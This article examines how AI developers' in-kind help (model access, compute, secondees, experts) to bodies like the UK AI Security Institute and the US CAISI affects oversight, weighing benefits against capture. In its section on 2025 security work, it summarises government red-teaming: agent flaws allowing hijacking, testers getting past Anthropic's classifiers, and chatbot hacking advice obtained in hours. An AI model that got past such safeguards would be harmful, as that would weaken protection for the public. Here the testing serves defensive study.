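# In-kind industry contributions to public AI oversight bodies

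## What AI developers give to public oversight bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI models, often before their public release. It has no legal right to early access, so each pre-deployment test requires the developer's agreement.

That agreement faltered in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic then restricted AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США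 уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models early without defying the administration, a story The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

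During those weeks, AISI lacked the consent of a foreign company. It still had its staff, money and computers, and British law did not change.

Other public AI oversight bodies (government institutes, regulators, commissions and official expert panels that evaluate AI or advise on its risks) also use resources that developers supply, including unreleased models, computing credits, test material, staff on loan and unpaid experts. Some observers regard this help as the only practical way for a government to learn what the newest systems can do, while others suspect that it biases oversight in the companies' favour.

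### What counts as an in-kind contribution

An in-kind contribution is a gift of something valuable other than money. A public body can spend a developer's cash with anyone, including the developer's competitors, but it can use credits for Anthropic's models only on those models. An in-kind gift therefore ties the recipient to the giver in a way that cash of the same value does not, although the cash may look worse in press coverage.

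A purchase differs from an in-kind contribution because the oversight body pays, holds a contract it can enforce, and can often switch to another supplier when the contract ends. When the law requires a developer to open a model or hand over documents, the developer is not making a contribution, because it has no choice. A legal right of access to models or documents that does not need the developer's consent is called statutory access.

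Some arrangements fall between these categories. A steep discount, for example, is part purchase and part gift. In the United States, a federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with an outside partner. The two pool staff, equipment and results, but the laboratory pays the partner no money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists one such agreement between its AI testing center and OpenMined, a nonprofit. Signing a contract also does not turn a contribution into a right. The oversight body still depends on the developer's goodwill if the developer can decline to renew or can leave its next model out.

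### The bodies that receive the help

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), set out three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers on a voluntary basis. Ministers decided from the start that it would not be a regulator. It does not certify models as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the minister's statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), described a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

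The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million per financial year and its technical staff at more than 100. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing in national programmes, but it shares that computing with other users, so the £1.5 billion is not part of its budget. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It did not say over how many years, so £66 million remains the best annual figure for now. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, lead the institute and signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that role.

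By October 2025 AISI had examined more than 30 models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But in 2024 a parliamentary committee found that AISI could not access some developers' models for the pre-deployment tests that were supposed to be central to its work, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called AISI's work "invaluable" but listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety arrangements. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when public and company safety assessments differ.

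The American counterpart, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, is smaller and less settled. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, also announced in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) announced to its staff and advisers as a transformation of the institute. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

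Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which is consistent with AISI's own figure.

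CAISI also has no permanent director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the head of NIST now fills in. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same story goes too far in saying that the center has stopped publishing its research, since NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extent to which AI raises a person's ability to do something. The complaint from Congress concerned only missing reports on how safely particular systems performed.

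NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the center's work, describes CAISSI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Some of its closeness to industry therefore comes from its mandate, regardless of what companies give it.

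An executive order of June 2026 lets the federal government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers' participation is still voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Officials settled the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders could not see what developers had been asked to provide.

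The European Union's AI Office is a regulator. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, while the office had a much broader and stronger mandate covering the whole EU market. The office is part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine a company that refuses access. Araujo and colleagues give the office's funding as €46.5 million, but this was set-up money in 2024 and is not directly comparable with the annual budgets of AISI and CAISSI.

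Temporary commissions and expert panels are the hardest bodies to generalize about, because governments create each one for a single task. They usually have a small secretariat, no laboratory and no power beyond the authority of their members, so models and computing matter much less to them than who the members are and who pays them. One example is the British government's 2023 plan for a report on the state of AI safety science, which grew into the International AI Safety Report. Under the plan, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, would chair a writing group of academics, representatives of participating countries would advise, and AISI would house the secretariat. The report would make no policy recommendations. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an existing panel of outside advisers.

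### Model access

Model access means permission and the technical means to test a model. The shallowest access lets testers send the model questions as a customer would. Deeper access can include internal information about how the developer built and tested the model, and a version with its safeguards removed, so that testers can also measure its ability to do tasks it would normally refuse.

Nobody can put a sensible price on replacing access to a developer's model. Training a comparable model would cost far more than AISI's yearly budget, and the government would end up with a different model. There is also no second supplier in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI withdraws access, Google can offer its own system for testing, but AISI will learn little about OpenAI's system from the results.

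A public body can partly make up for a lack of developer-provided access by waiting for a model's release and buying access like any other customer, but its tests then come later and are usually shallower. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The US center evaluated two such models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2. A government can therefore examine a foreign rival's open-weight model freely but needs permission to examine a domestic developer's unreleased one.

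The developer can withdraw access, and its home government can have access withdrawn just by asking, as the September episode showed. That is awkward for any country without leading developers of its own. The British MPs noted that the most advanced models mostly come from firms headquartered in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

### Compute and tools

Compute credits are prepaid or donated use of a company's cloud computers or its models, and the two tie an oversight body to the company in different ways. Several companies rent out cloud computers, and governments own large machines, so a body that loses free time on one cloud can pay to move its work elsewhere. AISI is well placed to do this because it has priority access to public computers. CAISI's $10 million would not buy much cloud computing, though it works with the Department of Energy, which runs some of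 the world's largest public supercomputers.

Credits for a particular closed model can come only from its developer or a cloud company selling on the developer's behalf, because a public supercomputer cannot run the model unless the developer hands over the weights.

In-kind contributions can be large. When the British government put £100 million of public money into a new AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits, according to HM Treasury. At face value, the credits equal up to three years of AISI's basic funding. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and does not evaluate its donors' models, so the gift is not evidence about AI testing. Face value is what a buyer would pay, and supplying the service probably costs the donors much less. A public body deciding whether to accept such credits should ask what it would have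 bought with its own money.

Tools and test material consist of testing software, sets of questions and specialist equipment. Public bodies have more alternatives to relying on developers for these. AISI releases its own evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use and build on, so smaller institutes need not borrow a developer's. Good test questions take expert time to write, but any competent team can write them. If a developer withdraws its software or questions, a public body may still be able to use the copies it has, but it cannot keep using a model on the developer's servers once the developer ends access. AISI's Alignment Project, a research fund that accepts donated cloud time, supports outside researchers rather than the institute's own testers.

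### Staff

A secondee works for one organisation on loan from another, where they keep a job or the right to return to it. Many AISI staff used to work in industry but are not secondees. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, once led the governance team at OpenAI, and AISI describes its technical staff as coming from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories. Staff who left industry for AISI draw a public salary, and their former employers cannot recall them. Their employment is therefore not a contribution from those employers, though old loyalties may still matter.

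Replacing a secondee costs a salary, which is a significant expense for a small body. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, CAISSI's whole appropriation would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire, regardless of its budget, and Obernolte withdrew a proposal to lift the cap.

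A public body can recruit people with general skills from universities, nonprofits and other companies, so it rarely depends on one supplier for them. But the engineers who built an unreleased model may be the only people who can explain why it behaves strangely in a test, so their help is better counted as part of model access. The company lending staff can end a secondment on whatever notice the agreement allows, and the secondee can also leave.

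### Volunteer experts

Commissions and panels often rely on outside specialists whom they do not pay. A specialist's time counts as a developer's contribution only if the developer pays the specialist during the service or arranges their participation. Time volunteered by an independent academic is not an industry contribution.

Expert time is the cheapest developer contribution to replace. Twenty experts working twenty days each at £1,000 a day would cost £400,000, less than one per cent of AISI's annual funding, though a commission with no budget would still struggle to pay it. An expert can also resign, and an employer can refuse the time off. It is harder to find people who have current knowledge of the best models and no tie to the companies that make them, because few people have that expertise and paying a fee does not create more of it.

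### Personal conflicts and institutional dependence

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could affect, or appear to affect, how someone performs a public duty. If an evaluator at AISI owns shares in the developer whose model she is evaluating, she can sell the shares or recuse herself, which means letting a colleague do the evaluation instead. Recusal works because the colleague does not own the shares.

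Institutional dependence is a body's reliance on an outside organisation for something it needs to do its work, whatever its staff personally own. An institute whose staff have no financial interests to declare is still dependent on a developer if it cannot run its next test unless that developer gives it access to the model. Recusal does not solve this, because a colleague who took over the test would need the same access, and an institute that recused itself from every developer it depended on would have none left to test. Possible remedies include a second supplier, a public substitute, a budget large enough to buy what the body now accepts as a gift, or a legal right to it.

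A secondee from an AI developer has a private reason to please a future boss, and the oversight body may also need their skills. Moving the secondee to another case deals with the conflict of interest but may worsen the body's shortage of skills.

Many people who worry about either problem have regulatory capture in mind, in which a public body is steered towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported a mild version of this worry from critics, who said the first institutes' relationship with industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality. Companies' gifts are only one possible cause of capture. A minister can favour an industry without receiving anything from it. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that CAISSI's findings might be muted in deference to technology companies, but they had in mind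 influence through the White House, which donated model access would do little to explain.

### What the evidence has to establish

A critic has to prove three things to show that a contribution has distorted oversight, and proving the first does not prove either of the others.

The first is dependence, meaning whether the body needs the contribution and whether it could get the same thing elsewhere in time. Budgets, agreements and supplier lists can usually show this. The question was settled for AISI and unreleased American models in September 2026.

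The next is influence, meaning that the contribution, or the fear of losing it, altered what the body did. If a developer offers five days of access and the evaluators drop a test that needs three weeks, the offer has shaped the work, even if nobody intended it to. Influence might also affect which topics the body chooses, when it publishes or how it words a draft. Evidence of influence has to come from internal drafts, correspondence and staff accounts, or from a pattern, such as gentler treatment of the developers who give the most.

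The last is a changed finding, meaning that the body reached or published a different conclusion than it otherwise would have. In the example, the finding changed if the three-week test would have uncovered a dangerous ability. If the longer test would have confirmed the five-day results, the developer influenced the work but not the finding. An independent team could determine which happened by testing the same model later, with more time. A joint exercise, such as the pre-deployment evaluation that NIST says the American and British institutes ran together, would be less useful for this because two teams with the same access may miss the same things.

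Help from developers can change a test's findings without making them worse. Engineers who remove a model's safeguards for the testers may help them discover more dangers than they would have found alone. A critic therefore has to show that the help made the findings worse, not just different, and choose a fair comparison. Almost any voluntary test looks compromised next to one by an ideal inspector with unlimited access, but a restricted test may look quite good compared with no test before release, which was AISI's actual alternative in September. Much of the disagreement about developers' help comes from people using different comparisons without saying so.

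The four contributions start from very different places on the question of dependence.

| Contribution | Supplier | Substitute | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Only the model's developer | None before release for a closed model; bought access afterwards; free download for open-weight models | The developer, sometimes at its home government's request |
| Compute and tools | Several cloud companies; only the developer or its resellers for a closed model | Public computers, paid cloud time, open-source testing software; none for a closed model's credits | The donor, within the terms of the gift |
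| Staff | Developers, universities, nonprofits | Salaried public staff, where budgets and hiring caps allow | The lending employer or the secondee |
| Volunteer experts | Developers, universities, independent specialists | Paid independent experts | The expert, or an employer who refuses the time |

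## The case for accepting developers' help

Defenders of developers' help rarely deny that public bodies depend on it. They argue that in most countries today, no testing would happen before release unless the developer agreed to it. They add that companies have expertise governments cannot afford, that voluntary work can begin before a parliament passes a law, and that companies will tell a tester things they would keep from a regulator.

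### Access before release

A public body that waits for a model's release can only warn people about a product they are already using. Testing earlier gives the developer time to change the model and the government time to prepare. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and had used that access to identify risks in advance, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

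The best example for this side is Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. A government that insisted on buying access like any other customer could not have tested it. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

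Defenders also want deep access, including to versions of a model without safeguards. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute credited OpenAI and Anthropic with supplying the "in-depth model access necessary to carry out this work", including tools and safeguard details that neither company makes public.

### The 2025 security work

The work was a series of joint projects that the two companies described in September 2025. Government specialists attacked the companies' systems to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming, and the companies fixed what the specialists found.

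OpenAI gave the US center, then called CAISI, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's team used that access to learn how the system's parts fit together, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

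OpenAI worked with AISI on safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep working. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, or retrained its filters.

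Anthropic gave US and UK government testers several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for attempts at misuse. The testers also received models with none, some or all of their protections, the filters' scores in real time, and documents that included known weaknesses. They found several ways past the filters. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but one discovery led it to redesign its safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic did not say how long the repairs took.

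The companies wrote these accounts, and both had an interest in reporting success. The public bodies supported the accounts, and NIST described "concrete security improvements" that followed from CAISI's research. CAISI and AISI are partners in the work, not neutral judges of it, but they could have objected if OpenAI had made up a one-day repair. The broader claims are harder to check. OpenAI reported that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger, but it published no before-and-after measurement.

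The repairs did not make later systems secure either. By May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and its red team had taken only about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star.

Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps testers discover more sophisticated weaknesses. This is very plausible, and OpenAI wrote that AISI found some failures that attackers without its access would have struggled to find. But nobody has published a comparison of the same team working with and without developers' help. CAISI's most striking result came from attacking a released product, so it is stronger evidence for cooperation in general than for access before release.

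### Expertise and pay

AISI pays its staff up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), except for senior leaders. Many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty", The Star reported. A company package worth $2 million a year would pay ten AISI researchers at the top rate. US federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

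Even a government that matched company pay would have trouble keeping its knowledge current. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for AISI knows how OpenAI built its models only up to the day she left, and AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could only happen inside the companies, at least with the access AISI then had.

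Governments also contribute knowledge. Anthropic described its work with the US nuclear security agency as combining the government's expertise in the field with industry's technical ability. Hiring experts cannot give a company access to classified information about weapons, or give a weapons laboratory access to an unreleased model.

AISI's success in recruiting weakens the argument from pay, however. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited it with drawing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. If an institute can recruit that well, it mainly needs the companies to provide engineers who know a particular unreleased model.

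The American center has further to go. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its readiness tasks under the administration's AI plan, more than eight times its appropriation. More money could close much of that gap. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, pointed out that the US government lacks model access, up-to-date methods and talent but could acquire all of them and evaluate models on its own. If so, working with the companies is a way to build capacity quickly, and a government could choose to build it more slowly and independently.

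### Testing before a law exists

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and persuaded each to give his government early access to new models. The team that would test them was a month old. By January 2025, AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch, TIME reported. The European Union, by contrast, began designing its AI institution in 2021 and launched the AI Office in early 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues.

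Sunak's agreement was quick partly because it was vague. The companies had promised "early or priority access", and British officials had to work out what that meant. The officials asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine the models from the inside. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the officials dropped the request. The government also worried that companies might watch its tests and adjust their models to pass. Eventually the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests on their servers, and AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models. AISI asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones.

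These negotiations shortened the head start, and AISI still lacked access to some developers' models, as MPs found in 2024. But through them AISI and CAISI had learned from practice by 2025 that safeguard prototypes, unprotected versions and live filter scores were worth having, knowledge that was not available to anyone drafting a law in 2023. A legislature that now wants to write a right of access can start from that list.

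### Keeping testers apart from regulators

Araujo and colleagues argued that institutes can collaborate with companies more easily if they leave regulation to other agencies. An institute that does not issue licenses or fines can also stay small and technical, with few of the procedures that a regulator needs to treat companies fairly.

A company might care whether the oversight body it helps can also fine it. In the 2025 projects, Anthropic gave its testers a record of known weaknesses in its safeguards. Its lawyers would presumably have examined that decision much more closely if the testers could have used the record as evidence for a fine.

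One difficulty with this argument is that companies may cooperate with a body that has no powers partly because they fear regulation by one that does. Araujo and colleagues themselves suggested that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused risked tougher enforcement.

The other difficulty is that defenders want the testing institute to advise regulators. If the institute tells regulators what a company shared in confidence, the company has nearly as much reason to hold back as it would with the regulator itself, but otherwise the regulator learns nothing from the company's candour. The institute could pass on its conclusions and withhold the raw documents, but a regulator may need the documents before it can act.

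Araujo and colleagues also saw advantages in combining the two jobs, since a regulator with its own technical staff might write sounder rules. The claim that companies are franker with a non-regulator is reasonable but untested. It could be tested by comparing what the same developer tells AISI with what it tells the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator, but nobody has published such a comparison.

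### Why companies want a capable public tester

OpenAI has asked the US government to strengthen CAISI, the body that tests its models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal published on 2 June 2026, the company called on Congress to make the center permanent and fund it adequately. It also wanted CAISI to have a director who reports to a cabinet-level official, access to classified computers, and freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay. Experienced AI researchers could serve temporary tours of duty there. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the law would require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before release.

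Under this plan, the center could recommend changes but not block a model. If the center missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the request for money and government scientists to Washington that week and urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before release. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this as asking for the capacity to evaluate models while opposing the authority to block them. In September OpenAI pressed Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI therefore no longer defends a purely voluntary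 system, although it still helps AISI and the US center under one.

OpenAI's public-spirited reasons for helping are believable. The company wrote that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, and that policymakers have little insight into how much AI is speeding up its own development. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued for federal testing on OpenAI's behalf, saying that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access to classified systems. A company that fears its product might help someone build a weapon has good reason to want a competent outsider to check it.

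Developers also have commercial reasons to help. Lehane wanted a single standard in place of a patchwork of state laws, and a repeatable testing process that gets models to government customers sooner. Schwartz observed in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that a favourable government evaluation would build public trust, and that OpenAI would not want a competitor to get one first. The 2025 projects also gave both companies months of expert security testing.

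The request can be sound even if the motives behind it are mixed. More money from Congress would let the center buy what it now has to accept as gifts, making it less dependent on OpenAI and other donors. The terms deserve more suspicion than the motives. Khan noted that if tests have a deadline and the center cannot block a release, they restrain developers only to the extent that the center can keep up with every major release. On $10 million a year it could not keep up, and developers could wait for the deadline to pass. Commercial interest does not force a company to propose such terms. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests.

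### Whether helping a company counts as overseeing it

Critics can still object that AISI and CAISI were doing the companies' quality control. Government experts found faults, the companies fixed them, and the products became easier to sell, a service that private security firms charge for. TIME wrote that AISI might look, from one angle, like a "taxpayer-funded helper" to companies that release potentially dangerous systems without asking anyone. According to NIST, the US institute already planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements when it signed its first agreements with them in 2024, before the 2025 projects.

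AISI says the work has two purposes, to help developers strengthen their systems and to help governments understand the risks. A single test can serve both, because a team that gets past a model's safeguards can send the developer a list of repairs and tell ministers how dangerous the model would be if misused. AISI's Jade Leung told TIME that decisions about such systems need a body that represents the public, and that only governments can legitimately make them. A government that cannot tell what a model does is badly placed to make those decisions, whatever powers it holds.

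The case for accepting developers' help holds when the findings reach someone besides the developer. AISI published its findings on Mythos, and security experts cited them widely. It also works with Britain's national security agencies on new threats. But it keeps much of its research private, and outsiders often cannot learn what it found or whether the company acted. A tester that reports a fault only to the company still helps keep the public safe, but it does not hold the company to account.

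To make their full case, defenders would need examples of a minister or agency acting differently because of a pre-release test, such as warning hospitals to patch their software or asking a developer to delay a release. They would also need to show that an institute will report an unwelcome result even when it expects to lose access to the next model for doing so. And they would have to answer the worry, recorded by Araujo and colleagues, that voluntary cooperation reduces the appetite for effective regulation. Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. It won, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that in November 2026 AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model. Only the ministers and officials involved could say whether the voluntary tests made that delay easier to tolerate.

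## The case that dependence distorts oversight

Critics of developers' help argue that even an honest public evaluator who relies on a company will tend to go easy on it. She may fear losing access, choose questions that the company's resources let her answer, depend on the company for facts, and share its engineers' outlook. Critics also expect the company to use the credibility it gains from her tests to oppose proposals for stricter rules.

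### Theories of capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was attacking the view that governments regulate mainly to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, quote the line and note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation* credits him with turning scholars' attention to businesses that want barriers against competitors. For example, an established company might support a costly licence because newcomers cannot afford it.

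AISI is a poor fit for this theory, since it issues no licences and cannot keep anyone out of the market. Later scholars widened the idea to include rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good policy, or when officials devise a bad one on their own.

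The legal scholar James Kwak described how regulators can come to favour an industry without being paid. In cultural capture, which he saw in finance, regulators adopt the industry's assumptions because they identify with its people, belong to the same networks or defer to their status. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related idea from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, information capture, in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit.

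Kwak's and Wagner's ideas suit AI testing better than Stigler's because they can apply to a body with no licensing power. But they concern regulators who can do their jobs without the companies' approval. AISI cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement, so critics also need an argument about how that dependence affects an evaluator's incentives.

### Fear of losing access

An evaluator who finds something embarrassing about a model has to weigh the value of publishing it against the risk that the developer will withhold the next model. As an illustration, let b be the public value of publishing the finding, V the public value of future access, and p the amount by which publishing raises the chance of losing that access. The evaluator publishes when b is greater than pV.

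Suppose b is 10 and V is 100. If publishing adds a 5% chance of losing access, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than b, so she publishes. At 20%, the expected loss is 20, so she holds back. The break-even point is b/V, or 10%.

A company can influence an evaluator without threatening her. She makes her own estimate of how likely it is to retaliate if she publishes bad news, perhaps from a remark in a meeting or a news story about another institute. She may well overestimate the risk, because if she never publishes bad news, she never learns how the company would have reacted.

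She is not corrupt either, since she is weighing one benefit to the public against another. If her estimates are right, withholding a finding may do the public more good than publishing it. But outsiders cannot see her estimates or count the findings she withheld, so they learn less from a favourable report.

Private repairs make it more tempting for an oversight body to withhold its findings. When OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI reported in 2025, the public got much of the benefit without publication. In such cases, b is only the extra benefit of publishing after a private repair, which may be small.

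It is hard to say which findings an evaluator would withhold, because a more serious finding has a higher b but also gives the company more reason to retaliate. If b were 30 and publishing raised the risk by 40 percentage points, the expected loss would be 40, so the evaluator would still withhold the finding.

V, the value of keeping access, can also be smaller than it looks. An evaluator who expects to hold back similar findings next year should not count the benefit of publishing them as part of V. If that benefit made up 60 of the 100, V would be 40. Even with a 20% risk of losing access, the expected loss would then be 8, and she should publish now.

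Three changes to her situation could make her publish the same finding.

| Situation | p | V at stake | pV | Decision when b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of losing access | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Publish |
| Higher risk of losing access | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | Hold back |
| Five developers, of which only one would withdraw | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | Publish |
| A legal right to most of the access | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Publish |
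| A company that would pay for withdrawing | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Publish |

Having several suppliers helps if the 100 is the combined value of access to five developers' models, worth 20 each, but not if the other four developers see the report and also become wary. It also does little for an institute that particularly needs one company's model.

A legal right of access would reduce what the developer can withhold. In the example, 30 of the 100 would still depend on the developer's goodwill, including help such as engineers' explanations of strange results, which a law can hardly compel in full.

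The risk to its reputation makes a company less likely to withdraw only if outsiders would notice the withdrawal and blame the company for it. When Anthropic restricted AISI's access in September 2026, it could cite a request from the White House as the reason.

### Which questions a tester asks

An evaluator may also miss an unwelcome finding because she chooses among the questions she has the means to answer. Without details of how models were trained, AISI's researchers mostly study what the finished models do. If developers offer prototypes of their safeguards, testers will spend time on safeguards. That may be a good use of their time, but the developers have influenced what gets tested by choosing what to offer.

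Experts on AI policy often worry about companies setting the agenda. Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and people from six American civil society organisations, three European ones and a British think tank. They did not contact anyone who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently, and two others settled the few disagreements.

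Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy (including lobbying) in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. The status of industry figures and influence over the media each came up in seven.

Agenda-setting includes choosing what to measure. An AI ethics researcher complained to Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, though it covers only a small part of the problems. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. On a point closer to donated computing, the leader of a think tank said that academics who need a company's computers may end up doing research that is useful to the company.

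The study is good evidence that informed people worry about these channels, but weaker evidence of how much effect the channels have. It counts how many experts named each channel, and the table may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The study also covers policymaking in Washington, at a time when AISI and its American counterpart were only a few months old. Private threats are the channel closest to an evaluator's fear of losing access, but Wei and colleagues left them out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant in the United States. The study therefore neither supports nor weakens that part of the critics' case.

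### Facts from the company

Companies know more about their models than any government does, and they choose what to share. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that companies could answer officials' questions slowly or incompletely. Companies can also promote selected examples of responsible use to suggest that regulation is unnecessary.

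A tester with access to a model can check some of the developer's claims herself. If the developer says the model refuses to help with cyberattacks, she can test that by asking it for such help. But she cannot easily discover documents the developer never mentioned or internal tests it did not share.

Wagner's version of the worry is that companies swamp officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues recently tested this by collecting 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and using a language model to extract the evidence each cited. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of equal length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study provided little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

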